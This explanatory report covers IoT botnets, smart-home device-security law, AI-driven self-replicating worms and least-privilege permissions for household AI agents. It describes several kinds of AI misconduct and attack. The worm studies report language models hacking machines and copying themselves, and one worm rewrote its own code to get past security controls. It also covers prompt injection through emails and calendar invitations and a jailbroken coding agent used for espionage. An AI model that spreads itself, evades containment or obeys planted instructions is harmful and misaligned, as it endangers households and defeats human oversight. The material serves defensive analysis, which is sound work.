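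On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people running them. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their largest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, about 48 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. The department also alleged that Kimwolf and JackSkid infected devices that firewalls traditionally shield from the internet.

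In May, police in Ottawa arrested Jacob Butler, 23, on a US extradition warrant. The Record's *Canadian man arrested, charged for running KimWolf DDos botnet* notes that Butler had earlier denied being "Dort", the online persona behind the Kimwolf botnet. He faced three computer-crime charges in Canada and one in the United States, where he could get up to ten years in prison if convicted, according to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026).

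*FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reported another takedown in July, of a relay network linked to variants of Mirai, ten years after the original. In August, US authorities disrupted a botnet that a China-linked group called QTFY had used to hide attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure (Ahmed, 2026, *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers*).

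These operations are worth doing because they remove the operator's control over the devices, but they don't fix the weakness in each home. Kimwolf recovered within days, which shows how little they can achieve while that weakness remains.

### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

Mirai could take over devices with just 62 logins because manufacturers had put the same few on enormous numbers of them. Household agents are even more alike. Every speaker of one brand may run the same model with the same tools, so a planted text that works in one home has a fair chance of working in the next. Manufacturers cannot realistically give each home its own model, the way they can give each camera its own password. But the similarity also helps defenders. After the calendar-invitation attacks, Google could change Gemini's defences centrally, which nobody could do for a camera with a fixed password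 and no updates.

Infections also lasted because owners did not notice them. An infected TV box still plays films, and Krebs thinks logging and interpreting a home's traffic is beyond most internet users. Even a warning may not help. When the internet provider working with Çetin and colleagues cut customers off, about a third of them ran a virus scanner on a PC, which could not clean a camera or a storage unit. Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small US internet provider, complained on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2026) about customers who refuse to believe that a TV box is using up their connection and typically reply, "But I bought it from Walmart/Amazon".

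An agent's actions can be easier to spot than a botnet's. People notice a boiler running in July, but they may miss a forwarded email. A log of the agent's actions helps only if somebody reads it, and AISI's tests suggested that asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for reading the log.

Antonakakis and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of devices can stay in use without security fixes after their manufacturers stop supporting them. This problem is smaller for an agent on a provider's servers, because the provider can replace the model overnight, and the agent stops working if the provider closes the service. An owner who runs a downloaded model at home has to replace it themselves. Either kind of agent may still be sending commands to a lock or camera that last received an update years ago.

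A router protects an agent even less than it protected the TV boxes. Kimwolf's operators first had to find a relay inside the home. Someone who sends a malicious invitation does not need one, because the assistant collects the text itself over a connection the router is supposed to allow.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All these botnets depended on running their operators' programs on other people's devices. An attacker who hijacks an agent can instead use the permissions it already has, without installing a program or stealing a password.

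Several familiar remedies are much weaker against a hijacked AI agent. Restarting an infected camera erased Mirai, but restarting a smart speaker doesn't remove a calendar invitation that contains malicious instructions. Changing the owner's password does not help if the agent's token remains valid, and issuing a new token gives the same powers to an agent that can still be tricked. A monitor on the home network might detect a TV box contacting thousands of strange addresses. A hijacked assistant is harder to detect because it contacts its usual servers and hub, and its command to open the door looks like a normal one.

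Attackers also want different things from a hijacked device and a hijacked agent. A botnet operator needs many internet connections and hardly cares who owns the devices or whether they are cameras or photo frames. An agent is valuable for what it can open, read or buy in one particular home. Attacks on agents may therefore be rarer but do more damage to each household, although nobody has a reliable count of such attacks outside research. An AI model that could spread by itself through household devices would have both the reach of a botnet and the powers of an agent.

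Botnets are good evidence that a cheap device around the agent can be malicious from its first day in the house, and that an outsider can reach other devices there. They provide almost no evidence about how often a stranger's text will cause an assistant to misuse its permissions. Prompt injection tests are a better guide to that.

### What device-security law requires

Governments and standards bodies have responded mainly by setting rules for manufacturers. Much of this work builds on the European standard ETSI EN 303 645, whose 13 groups of security provisions begin with a ban on universal default passwords.

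| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary standard, published in June 2020 and revised in September 2024 | No universal default passwords; a way to report flaws; secure updates; no unused network services left open |
| UK product security law | Binding since 29 April 2024 | No universal default or easily guessed passwords; a published contact for reporting flaws; a stated minimum period of security updates |
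| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force since 10 December 2024; reporting duties from 11 September 2026; main product duties from 11 December 2027 | Prompt reports of exploited flaws; secure default settings; security fixes for a support period that is normally at least five years |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary label under rules adopted in March 2024; its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 | Compliance with baseline security criteria; a code that leads buyers to details such as the support period |

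The UK rule requires each password to be unique to the product or chosen by the user, which addresses the weakness that Mirai first exploited. It would not have stopped the version that attacked a flaw in routers, and it does not fix devices that people bought before the law took effect. It would also do little against Kimwolf, because the TV boxes' debugging service required no password. The ETSI standard includes a provision on disabling unused services, but the UK made only a few of the standard's provisions compulsory. A seller who ships malware on purpose is unlikely to follow either the rule or the standard.

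The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products that were already on the market. From December 2027, manufacturers must also assess a product's security risks before selling it and design it to limit the effects of an incident. General-purpose home assistants, smart locks and security cameras count as "important" products, which face stricter checks. The act also covers cloud processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, which should include much of the software behind a smart speaker.

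None of the four measures sets out what an AI agent may do with a device. For example, none requires an assistant to ask before it unlocks a door or forbids it to turn off a boiler in freezing weather. The European act comes closest, because a manufacturer could hardly leave prompt injection out of its risk assessment for a home assistant, and regulators could treat a missing safeguard as a design failure. The act's access rules are less certain to help, because they require protection against unauthorised access and a hijacked assistant has authorised access to the lock.

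The reporting duty also treats the two kinds of failure differently. If burglars began using planted invitations to get the assistant to open doors, its manufacturer would probably have to report an exploited flaw. If the agent opened a door by mistake, with no attacker involved, the manufacturer would have to report it only if it met the act's separate test for a severe security incident.

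## Can an AI model spread by itself through household devices?

Mirai's original version could enter only devices that accepted one of its 62 logins. A program that uses a language model could instead examine each device and work out a way in. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In 2026 three research groups tested AI-driven worms, or large parts of them, in laboratories. All three got working copies onto other machines, but none showed a model running entirely on ordinary household devices and spreading among them without help from a more powerful computer.

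### What a worm gains and loses by using a language model

A conventional worm can infect only devices with the flaws its programmers chose, so patching those flaws stops it. A model can read an unfamiliar device's response, identify a possible weakness, and change its approach when an attempt fails. It can also use information about flaws disclosed after its training ended.

A language model's size limits which household devices can run it. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and whatever runs the model must hold them in memory. Even compressed to four bits each, nine billion parameters take up about 4.5 gigabytes and 26 billion take up about 13, while a cheap TV box may have 4 gigabytes in total. A worm's designer could use a smaller model, split a large one across several devices, or keep the model on one powerful machine that weaker devices send requests to.

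Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested small language models on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was a 768-megabyte file and generated about 13 tokens, or word fragments, per second while the computer kept running the lights. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, although the test was not connected to any real lights. The four-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory, but the computer had only 3 gigabytes free. Six prompts are too few to measure reliability, but the test shows how little memory such a computer has for a more capable model.

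Copying a model also takes time. Sending a 4.5-gigabyte file to another house would take half an hour on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second.

### From separate skills to working copies

The UK's AISI had earlier tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's parameters. The models succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving rapidly, but AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

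In May 2026 a team at Palisade Research, a US safety group, got AI models to break into a vulnerable computer, install a model there and give it the same instructions. The new copy could then attack another target. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts using a single A100, a graphics processor made for data centres. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, though it installed a copy of Qwen rather than of itself. The older Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent.

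### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at the University of Toronto, let a worm spread for much longer in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm used an unmodified, freely available model published in 2025. The team released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, starting from one infected machine and giving the worm no further help.

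On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities in the network of 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 (61.8 per cent). The paper also states that the worm broke into 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The correct share of the 33 machines is 70 per cent.

Only 44 per cent of attempts to gain control succeeded, and about two-thirds of the failures came from errors in the attack code the model wrote. New copies of the worm made up for this by repeatedly trying machines that earlier copies had failed to enter.

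The worm exploited published flaws and common mistakes such as default passwords, and did not discover any new flaws. On three additional machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, the worm used public information about those flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Security updates would still have blocked these routes, but owners would have less time to install them.

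Copies of the worm on the simulated connected devices sent their requests to machines with powerful graphics processors instead of running the model themselves. In the main experiment, a shared pool of the researchers' own processors handled every request, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a hijacked machine. The team tested that separately, and the full installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent).

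The model needed a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which very few homes have. On the project's website, Guan and colleagues list laptops and cameras among the devices such a worm could take over. In the example household, a copy on the camera would have to keep contacting a powerful computer elsewhere for instructions.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. The researchers therefore enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it. The same precaution makes sense in a home, because a minimum boiler temperature offers little protection if it is only a setting on a hub that the worm fully controls.

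### Anthropic's tests with TV boxes

In October, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a nine-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The model showed an adaptability that Mirai lacked, but setting up a model on a device is a different task from breaking into it.

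They also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and costing about $55. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second. The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target. If a target took 300 queries with 200-token answers, the 15 boxes would need about 43 hours just to write the answers. Saxton's tiny model could write the same amount in 77 minutes, but it made up a garage light, so it is unlikely to be able to plan a successful break-in.

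In the spreading test, Anthropic placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself and set up a working model on each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2, a large downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other downloadable model completed the whole process.

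The test left out two of the hardest parts. The emulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the worm did not need to break in. The model directing the spread also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small to run it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers disclosed both limits and called the result an upper bound on real-world success. In a real attack that depended on such a server, shutting it down would stop the copies from getting further directions.

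Smaller models could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A worm could therefore become more effective as it spreads, without anyone retraining its model.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think small worms that carry their own models may be possible soon after. The forecast is about skill in a simplified test, so it does not mean that household devices will face such a worm by the end of 2026. The researchers wrote, as quoted by Saxton, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

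### How strong are the objections?

Many critics think the targets were too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" (quoted in Nolan). He complained that Anthropic's own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

The complaint about instructions matters for whether an AI would decide to spread on its own, but much less for crime, since a criminal would give the same instructions. The missing login is a more serious limitation for most devices, though it is realistic for TV boxes like those in the Kimwolf botnet, many of which accepted commands without a password.

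Kimwolf also shows that attackers do not need AI to take over those boxes. An AI-driven worm would help attackers most where simple methods fail, such as on better-protected hubs and laptops, but Anthropic's test did not measure how much it would help there.

The other two studies also used weak targets. Euronews (2026) reported that Palisade's target computers contained planted flaws. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected poorer results in a business with even moderate monitoring. In the Toronto experiment, every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran antivirus software, and all could contact each other.

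These conditions make the Toronto results a poor guide to a well-run company, but some of them are closer to those in a home. Many household devices cannot run antivirus software, and often they all share one network. The main difference is that some household devices may have no flaw the worm can exploit, so the test does not justify estimating that a worm would take over 62 per cent of a household's devices.

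Another objection is file size. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported experts' doubts that a worm could move hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored business network without attracting attention. This is a good argument against worms that carry the largest models, but it is weaker for a 4.5-gigabyte model, which is about the size of a film, especially when the device receiving it is a TV box. Few households monitor their networks closely enough to notice the transfer.

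Even so, a small file would not hide the rest of an attack. The Toronto team deliberately gave its worm no means of hiding, and the worm left recognisable patterns in network traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment is stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

Reports of actual attacks suggest a more ordinary danger for now, which is people using AI agents to carry out attacks. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used a jailbroken copy of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operations, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. Attackers can do this from their own computers, without installing a model on a household device.

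In the example household, an adaptive worm would make the later steps of an attack more plausible. It could spend days on the TV box looking for the second weakness it needs to enter the hub or the laptop, with little effort from the attacker. Once it controlled the hub, it could operate the lock and the boiler without fitting a copy of itself onto either.

### What a doubling time of days means for response

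Zhou and Freeman expect that a worm of this kind might spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over a period of days. For example, a worm that started with ten devices and doubled every three days would infect 10,240 devices in 30 days. Mirai grew from 834 devices to 11,000 in about ten minutes, while this hypothetical worm would need about 11 days for the same growth.

The slower pace helps only if someone removes infections during those days. The table compares three cases, assuming that cleaned devices stay clean and the worm always has more targets.

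| Day | No cleaning | Devices cleaned after 10 days on average | Devices cleaned after 3 days on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4 |
| 15 | 320 | 71 | 2 |
| 21 | 1,280 | 157 | 1 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 510 | fewer than 1 |

The outbreak shrinks if infections last less than 4.3 days on average, which is the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Owners who don't know that a TV box is infected will rarely act that quickly. An automatic update could work in time if the manufacturer still supports the device, but preparing the update also takes time. The outbreak would have time to double once in the 72 hours that the Cyber Resilience Act allows for a fuller notification.

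The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody has measured outside a laboratory. If the number of infected devices doubled every day and a half, the same ten devices would become about 10.5 million in 30 days if none were cleaned. Real growth could also be much slower than in either case. In the Toronto experiment, the number of infected machines at first rose in a roughly straight line, then levelled off as the worm reached harder targets. The worm took about five days to infect half the network.

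A single clean-up would achieve little if the devices stayed vulnerable. Removing nine-tenths of the infections on day 30 would leave 1,024, about as many as on day 20, and the worm would return to its day-30 size in ten days. Seizing a control server might not help either, because a worm that carried its own model could keep spreading without the server.

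## How narrow can an agent's permissions over devices and accounts be made?

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. Household assistants usually have far more. Once an owner links the assistant to the hub during set-up, it can operate every device the hub controls. In the example household, that link means an attacker could use a malicious email to control the front door through the assistant. Narrower permissions would limit what the assistant could do if it were tricked or made a mistake, though they would not make it harder to trick.

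### What a permission can depend on

| Basis of the permission | Example rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The assistant may operate the boiler but not the lock | It turns the boiler off in a frost |
| Action | It may lock the door but not unlock it | It locks someone out |
| Value | It may set the heating between 16 and 21°C | It changes the setting every few seconds |
| Time | It may start the vacuum between 9 am and 5 pm | A planted instruction waits until 9 am |
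| Person asking | A child may play music but not place orders | A recording passes for an adult's voice |
| What the agent has just read | It may not unlock doors after opening an email | It saves the email's instruction to memory and obeys it later |

An owner can combine these rules, and may also need to limit how often the assistant can repeat an action. In one earlier experiment, researchers rapidly switched fluorescent lights on and off, which could cause seizures in people with epilepsy. A rule that allows the assistant to switch a light would not prevent that attack, because it allows each individual switch.

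Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the rules. The software that attaches the access token can check each command against a list of allowed commands and refuse any others. Telling the model in its prompt never to unlock the door is much weaker, because text written by a stranger can cause the model to ignore the prompt.

### SmartThings apps with too much access

Smart-home platforms gave apps overly broad permissions before they had AI agents. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined the source code of 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings. The platform grouped related commands into "capabilities", and an app that needed one command received the whole group. An app that locked the door automatically could therefore also unlock it. At least 276 of the apps (55 per cent) did not use all the access their capabilities gave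 them.

The platform also gave apps capabilities they had never requested, because an owner who let an app use a device gave it access to everything the device could do. An app that asked only to read a lock's battery level could also open the lock and set its entry codes. This affected at least 213 apps (43 per cent), and their developers could not prevent it. Sixty-eight apps, some of which may be among the 213, were already using capabilities they had not requested. One that brightened the lights to wake people also changed the lights' colour, which it had not asked to do. Removing the extra access would have broken such features.

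The researchers then showed how an intruder could exploit this. They could steal the access token of an Android app that locked and unlocked a door if a user clicked a link and logged in on the real SmartThings website. They used the token to add a new PIN to the lock, although the app had no feature for setting PINs. The PIN would have kept working even after the developer fixed the app.

Samsung has since retired the system that ran these apps, so the percentages are weak evidence about SmartThings today. But a developer could easily repeat the mistake with an agent by giving it a single tool that can both lock and unlock a door, with no other software checking which action the agent requests.

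### Why the action and the person matter

He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States for *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*. Each participant considered one of 22 actions in the home and decided whether each of six people (a spouse, a teenager, a young child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour) should be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

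The answers varied between actions on the same device. On average, 32.5 per cent of participants would never let the other person play music on a voice assistant, while 59.7 per cent would never let them order goods. For a smart lock, 76.8 per cent would never let the other person delete its activity log. The answers varied even more by relationship. Averaged over all the actions, 93.5 per cent would always give a spouse access, but 0.7 per cent would always give it to a neighbour.

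Only about 19 people considered each action, so the exact figures for single actions are unreliable. For example, the 5.3 per cent who would always let a teenager shop online were probably one person. The questions were also hypothetical. Large differences, such as the one between spouses and neighbours, are more convincing.

Setting these preferences by hand would take 132 decisions (22 actions for each of six people), before adding any rules about time or place. To reduce that work, He and colleagues suggest defaults that would suit most households. Anyone at home could adjust the lights, only a spouse could buy things without asking, and nobody could delete logs.

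A system can also notify the owner of an action instead of forbidding it. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested an app in people's homes that combined access limits with notices about changes other residents had made. A notice is enough when an agent turns on a light, but if it unlocks the front door, a burglar may already be inside when the notice arrives.

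Both studies concerned people. Permissions are harder to set for an AI agent because it acts for whoever is speaking, and it may mistake a broadcast for a person. He et al. mention a Burger King television advertisement that made Google Home speakers read out a Wikipedia page about the Whopper. The agent also needs a rule for emails. One reasonable approach is to give any text the permissions of the person who wrote it, so that a stranger's email could control only what a stranger is allowed to control.

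### Matter's access control lists

Matter, the standard that lets devices from different makers work together, has its own permission system. A group of Matter devices and controllers that share a root certificate is a fabric. Each device stores an access control list that says who in the fabric may do what to it. The list uses four levels:

- **View** allows a controller to read the device's state.
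- **Operate** allows it to send commands.
- **Manage** allows it to change the device's configuration.
- **Administer** allows full control, including changes to the list.

A list can grant different levels of access to different groups of functions on one device. It cannot let an agent lock a door without also letting it unlock the door, because both commands require Operate. The levels work better for heating, because a Matter thermostat can store a minimum temperature that only a controller with Manage can change. Operate is enough to adjust the temperature above that minimum, so an agent with Operate could make the house chilly but could not lower the setting far enough to freeze the pipes.

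Matter's permission levels do not help much if the agent runs on the controller, as it may when a smart speaker is also the hub. Matter treats controllers as administrators, so the devices will accept any valid command the speaker sends. Limits on the agent have to come from software on the speaker or at the company that runs the agent.

A device can also belong to several fabrics at once, for example one run by Apple Home and another by Alexa. Each fabric has its own entries in the device's list. If an owner connects a lock to both systems and then restricts it in Apple Home, the restriction does not apply to Alexa, and an email that manipulates Alexa could still get it to unlock the door. The owner would have to restrict the lock in both systems or remove it from one.

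### Copying a Matter controller

Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), a team at the University of Georgia, showed in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* how someone with brief access to a home could bypass these lists altogether. They identified seven flaws, three in Matter's design and four in how manufacturers implement it.

| Flaw | How it helps an intruder | Main remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|
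| Controllers need no certification (design) | Anyone can build a working controller | Repeated checks of controllers as well as devices |
| Devices in a fabric share some secret keys (design) | One planted device can collect them | Stronger protection for stored keys |
| Devices with the same credentials look identical (design) | A copy can pass for the original | Credentials tied to one piece of hardware |
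| Devices keep credentials unprotected | An intruder can copy them from a chip | Encrypted storage and secure chips |
| Controllers let owners admit uncertified devices | A home-made device can join | No option to override a failed check |
| Credentials last for years, more than ten in the tests | Stolen copies keep working | Regular checks that reject old credentials |
| Products have exposed connections, such as USB ports | An intruder can extract files | Stronger protection for stored keys |

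The researchers opened a commercial smart plug, attached a reader to its memory chip and copied the contents in about 20 minutes. Their software then found the plug's private key in less than five minutes. They also used an exposed USB port on a commercial controller to extract the fabric's root key, which signs the credentials of new devices.

Researchers loaded a controller's credentials onto a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The Pi could then command every device in the test home, including devices added later. It could also intercept and alter messages between the real controller and a device. This raised the average response time from 9.4 to 19.6 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice.

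A copied plug is much less dangerous than a copied controller. The copied plug can send false readings and intercept commands meant for the real plug. But the plug's memory held no root key, and the other devices' access control lists should stop a plug from commanding them.

The attacker needs technical skill, time alone in the home and an interest in that particular household. The researchers have in mind a controlling partner, a landlord or a short-term guest. They tested only two controllers, two commercial devices and some development boards, so the results do not show how many Matter products are vulnerable. But restricting the assistant would not help a victim, because the copied controller sends its commands directly to the devices.

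### What the main platforms let owners withhold

He et al. found the controls on sale in 2018 crude. The Nest thermostat gave an additional user either full control or none. Apple's HomeKit could limit a person to viewing devices, or to controlling them only from inside the home. The platforms have since added controls, and the table lists useful ones that were available by 2025. Newer agents such as Gemini for Home and Alexa+ may handle some of them differently.

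| Platform | What an owner can withhold | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home | Unlocking by voice without a PIN, on supported locks; full administrator rights for other household members | Most protection covers a few sensitive actions |
| Alexa | Unlocking by voice, which needs a PIN; purchases by voice | An approved lock or payment card is available for many kinds of request |
| Apple Home | Remote control and editing, for each person; a guest's access to locks outside set hours | The limits apply to people more than to the assistant |
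| SmartThings | The power to send commands, for outside programs that only need to read | Permission to command a lock covers both locking and unlocking |
| Home Assistant | Any chosen device, separately for each voice assistant | An assistant that can use a lock can also unlock it |

None of these settings depends on what the agent has just read, which is the limit that would do most against a malicious email.

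Home Assistant comes closest to the full range in the first table, but the owner has to write short scripts to get there. For example, the owner can write a script that accepts only temperatures from 16 to 21°C and give the agent access to that script instead of the thermostat. A similar script could let the agent lock the door but not unlock it. If the owner also gives the agent a general access token for Home Assistant, the agent can bypass the scripts.

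### Scope, expiry and the DJI Romo breach

An access token can have an expiry date as well as a limited scope, and the owner or the service can revoke it early. Expiry and revocation mainly help against someone who has copied a token. They do little against a hijacked agent, which can use a new token just as it used the old one.

Many home devices do little to limit the use of a stolen token. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems*, tested two smart plugs, a bulb, two cameras and a SmartThings hub. Each plug accepted the same credential for all 120 commands, and the devices' credentials still worked after a router reboot. They could often record a command and replay it from another computer on the network. They did not decrypt the traffic, so the successful replays are stronger evidence than their description of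 the tokens.

The DJI Romo breach of February 2026 happened because a token for one robot vacuum also worked on thousands of others. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with its token. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). A social media post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* put the number at more than 10,000. He could watch live video, listen through microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

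The vacuums communicated through an MQTT broker that let a program subscribe to many topics at once with a wildcard. The broker checked that Azdoufal had a valid token but not which vacuums' topics he was entitled to read (DroneXL, 2026). His program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI encrypted the connections, but encryption protected messages only from outsiders, and the broker had accepted Azdoufal as a legitimate customer.

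Any Romo owner could get a valid token, so nobody had to steal one and an earlier expiry date would not have helped. Only DJI could fix the fault, by making its servers check that each request was for one of the customer's own devices. It deployed updates on 8 and 10 February, and owners did not have to do anything. DroneXL reported on 17 February that at least one other vulnerability remained.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the problem itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. The statement also lists three security certifications for the Romo, including one for the European standard ETSI EN 303 645, but does not say whether the certifiers examined the server check that failed.

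A similar fault in Shark's robot vacuums let an intruder use a certificate stolen from one vacuum to run commands with full system privileges on others served from the same Amazon cloud region. The flaw exposed camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. A researcher reported it in March, but Shark had not fixed it by July (James, 2026, *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*).

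Restricting the assistant would not have protected the example household from either fault, because the intruder would come through the manufacturer's servers. The vacuum's blast radius of zero in the earlier table may also be too low, because an intruder who used the Shark flaw to take full control of its software could attack other devices on the home network.

### When the agent should ask first

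Asking the owner to approve an action works only if the owner reads the request, and people stop paying attention to requests they see often, an effect psychologists call habituation. In a 2015 brain-scanning study by Anderson and colleagues, activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and kept falling after that.

Even people who read a permission request may not understand it. Fernandes and colleagues surveyed 22 SmartThings users about an app that monitored batteries. More than 70 per cent were interested in installing it and would let it use their door lock, but only 14 per cent (about three people) realised that it could steal the lock's PIN codes. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible because the platform asked owners to choose a device without telling them what the app could do with it.

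An assistant that carried out 40 commands a day and asked the owner to approve each one would make 14,600 requests a year. If it asked only before unlocking the door, perhaps twice a day, it would make 730, and the owner would be more likely to notice a strange one.

Fernandes and colleagues point out that opposite commands can carry very different risks. Turning an oven on can start a fire, while turning it off is relatively safe. An agent should therefore ask before it:

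- unlocks a door or opens a window
- turns on an oven or another appliance that could start a fire
- spends more than a small agreed amount
- sends messages, files or camera footage to someone new
- deletes recordings or logs
- changes its own permissions

The agent can adjust lights, lock the door at night or change the heating within a safe range without asking. Some actions, such as turning the boiler off in freezing weather, are too dangerous to depend on someone's hurried approval on a phone, so the software should block them. Emergency alarms should sound without approval.

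Ordinary software should write the approval request from the command it is about to send, for example "Unlock front door now?", because a hijacked agent could describe the same action as a routine security check. Approval on a phone that the owner must unlock is safer than a spoken "yes", which could come from a television or a visitor. In the calendar-invitation attack, the owner set off the planted instructions just by saying "thank you".

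### A policy for the example household

Suppose the household gives its assistant different permissions in different sessions. In any session that opens an email or calendar entry, the assistant can read mail but not send it, set the heating between 16 and 21°C, and start, stop or dock the vacuum. It has no token for the shopping account or the hub. A small program between the assistant and the hub passes on the permitted heating and vacuum commands and rejects everything else.

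A stranger who steers the assistant by email can now reach only three components (the assistant, the boiler and the vacuum) instead of seven.

| Compromised component | Within reach before | Within reach after |
|---|---:|---:|
| TV box | 9 | 9 |
| Laptop | 8 | 5 |
| Mail and calendar account | 7 | 3 |
| Assistant | 7 | 7 |
| Hub | 4 | 4 |

The laptop's figure falls because an intruder there can reach the devices only by planting a message for the assistant, though they can still use the saved logins to both accounts. The assistant's figure does not change, because it applies to someone who takes over all the assistant's software, for example by breaking into the provider's servers, and so can start a session without the restrictions.

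The reduction to three also depends on keeping the stranger's text out of other sessions. The restrictions have to last for the whole conversation, since an attacker can plant an instruction that a later remark triggers. The session must not write to the assistant's long-term memory or pass requests to an agent with wider permissions, because either could let the text reach the lock.

The three remaining components can still cause trouble. An attacker could run the heating at 21°C all summer or start the vacuum at 3 a.m. The assistant could also repeat a lie from the email, such as a fake bank warning, and persuade the owner to do something the assistant cannot do itself.

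The policy also rules out some useful tasks. The assistant cannot read a school's email and order the items on its list, or let a plumber in at the time given in a message. The owner can order the items through the shop's app, or start a new session and say when to open the door. But pasting the whole email into the new session would also bring in any instructions a stranger had put in it. A more flexible agent would track which information came from the email and restrict only the actions that depend on it.

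The policy does nothing about the TV box, because an attacker there goes over the home network instead of through the assistant.

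## Can the agent be built so that outside text cannot choose its actions?

Many defences against prompt injection try to recognise malicious text before the agent obeys it. They reduce the number of successful attacks but do not limit the damage from those that succeed, and an attacker can keep trying because email costs almost nothing to send. If each malicious message has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the filter were ten times as good, the attacker would need about 1,000 messages for the same chance.

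Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 99 per cent, so some targets probably resisted almost every wording.

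A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards. Newer models do better. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

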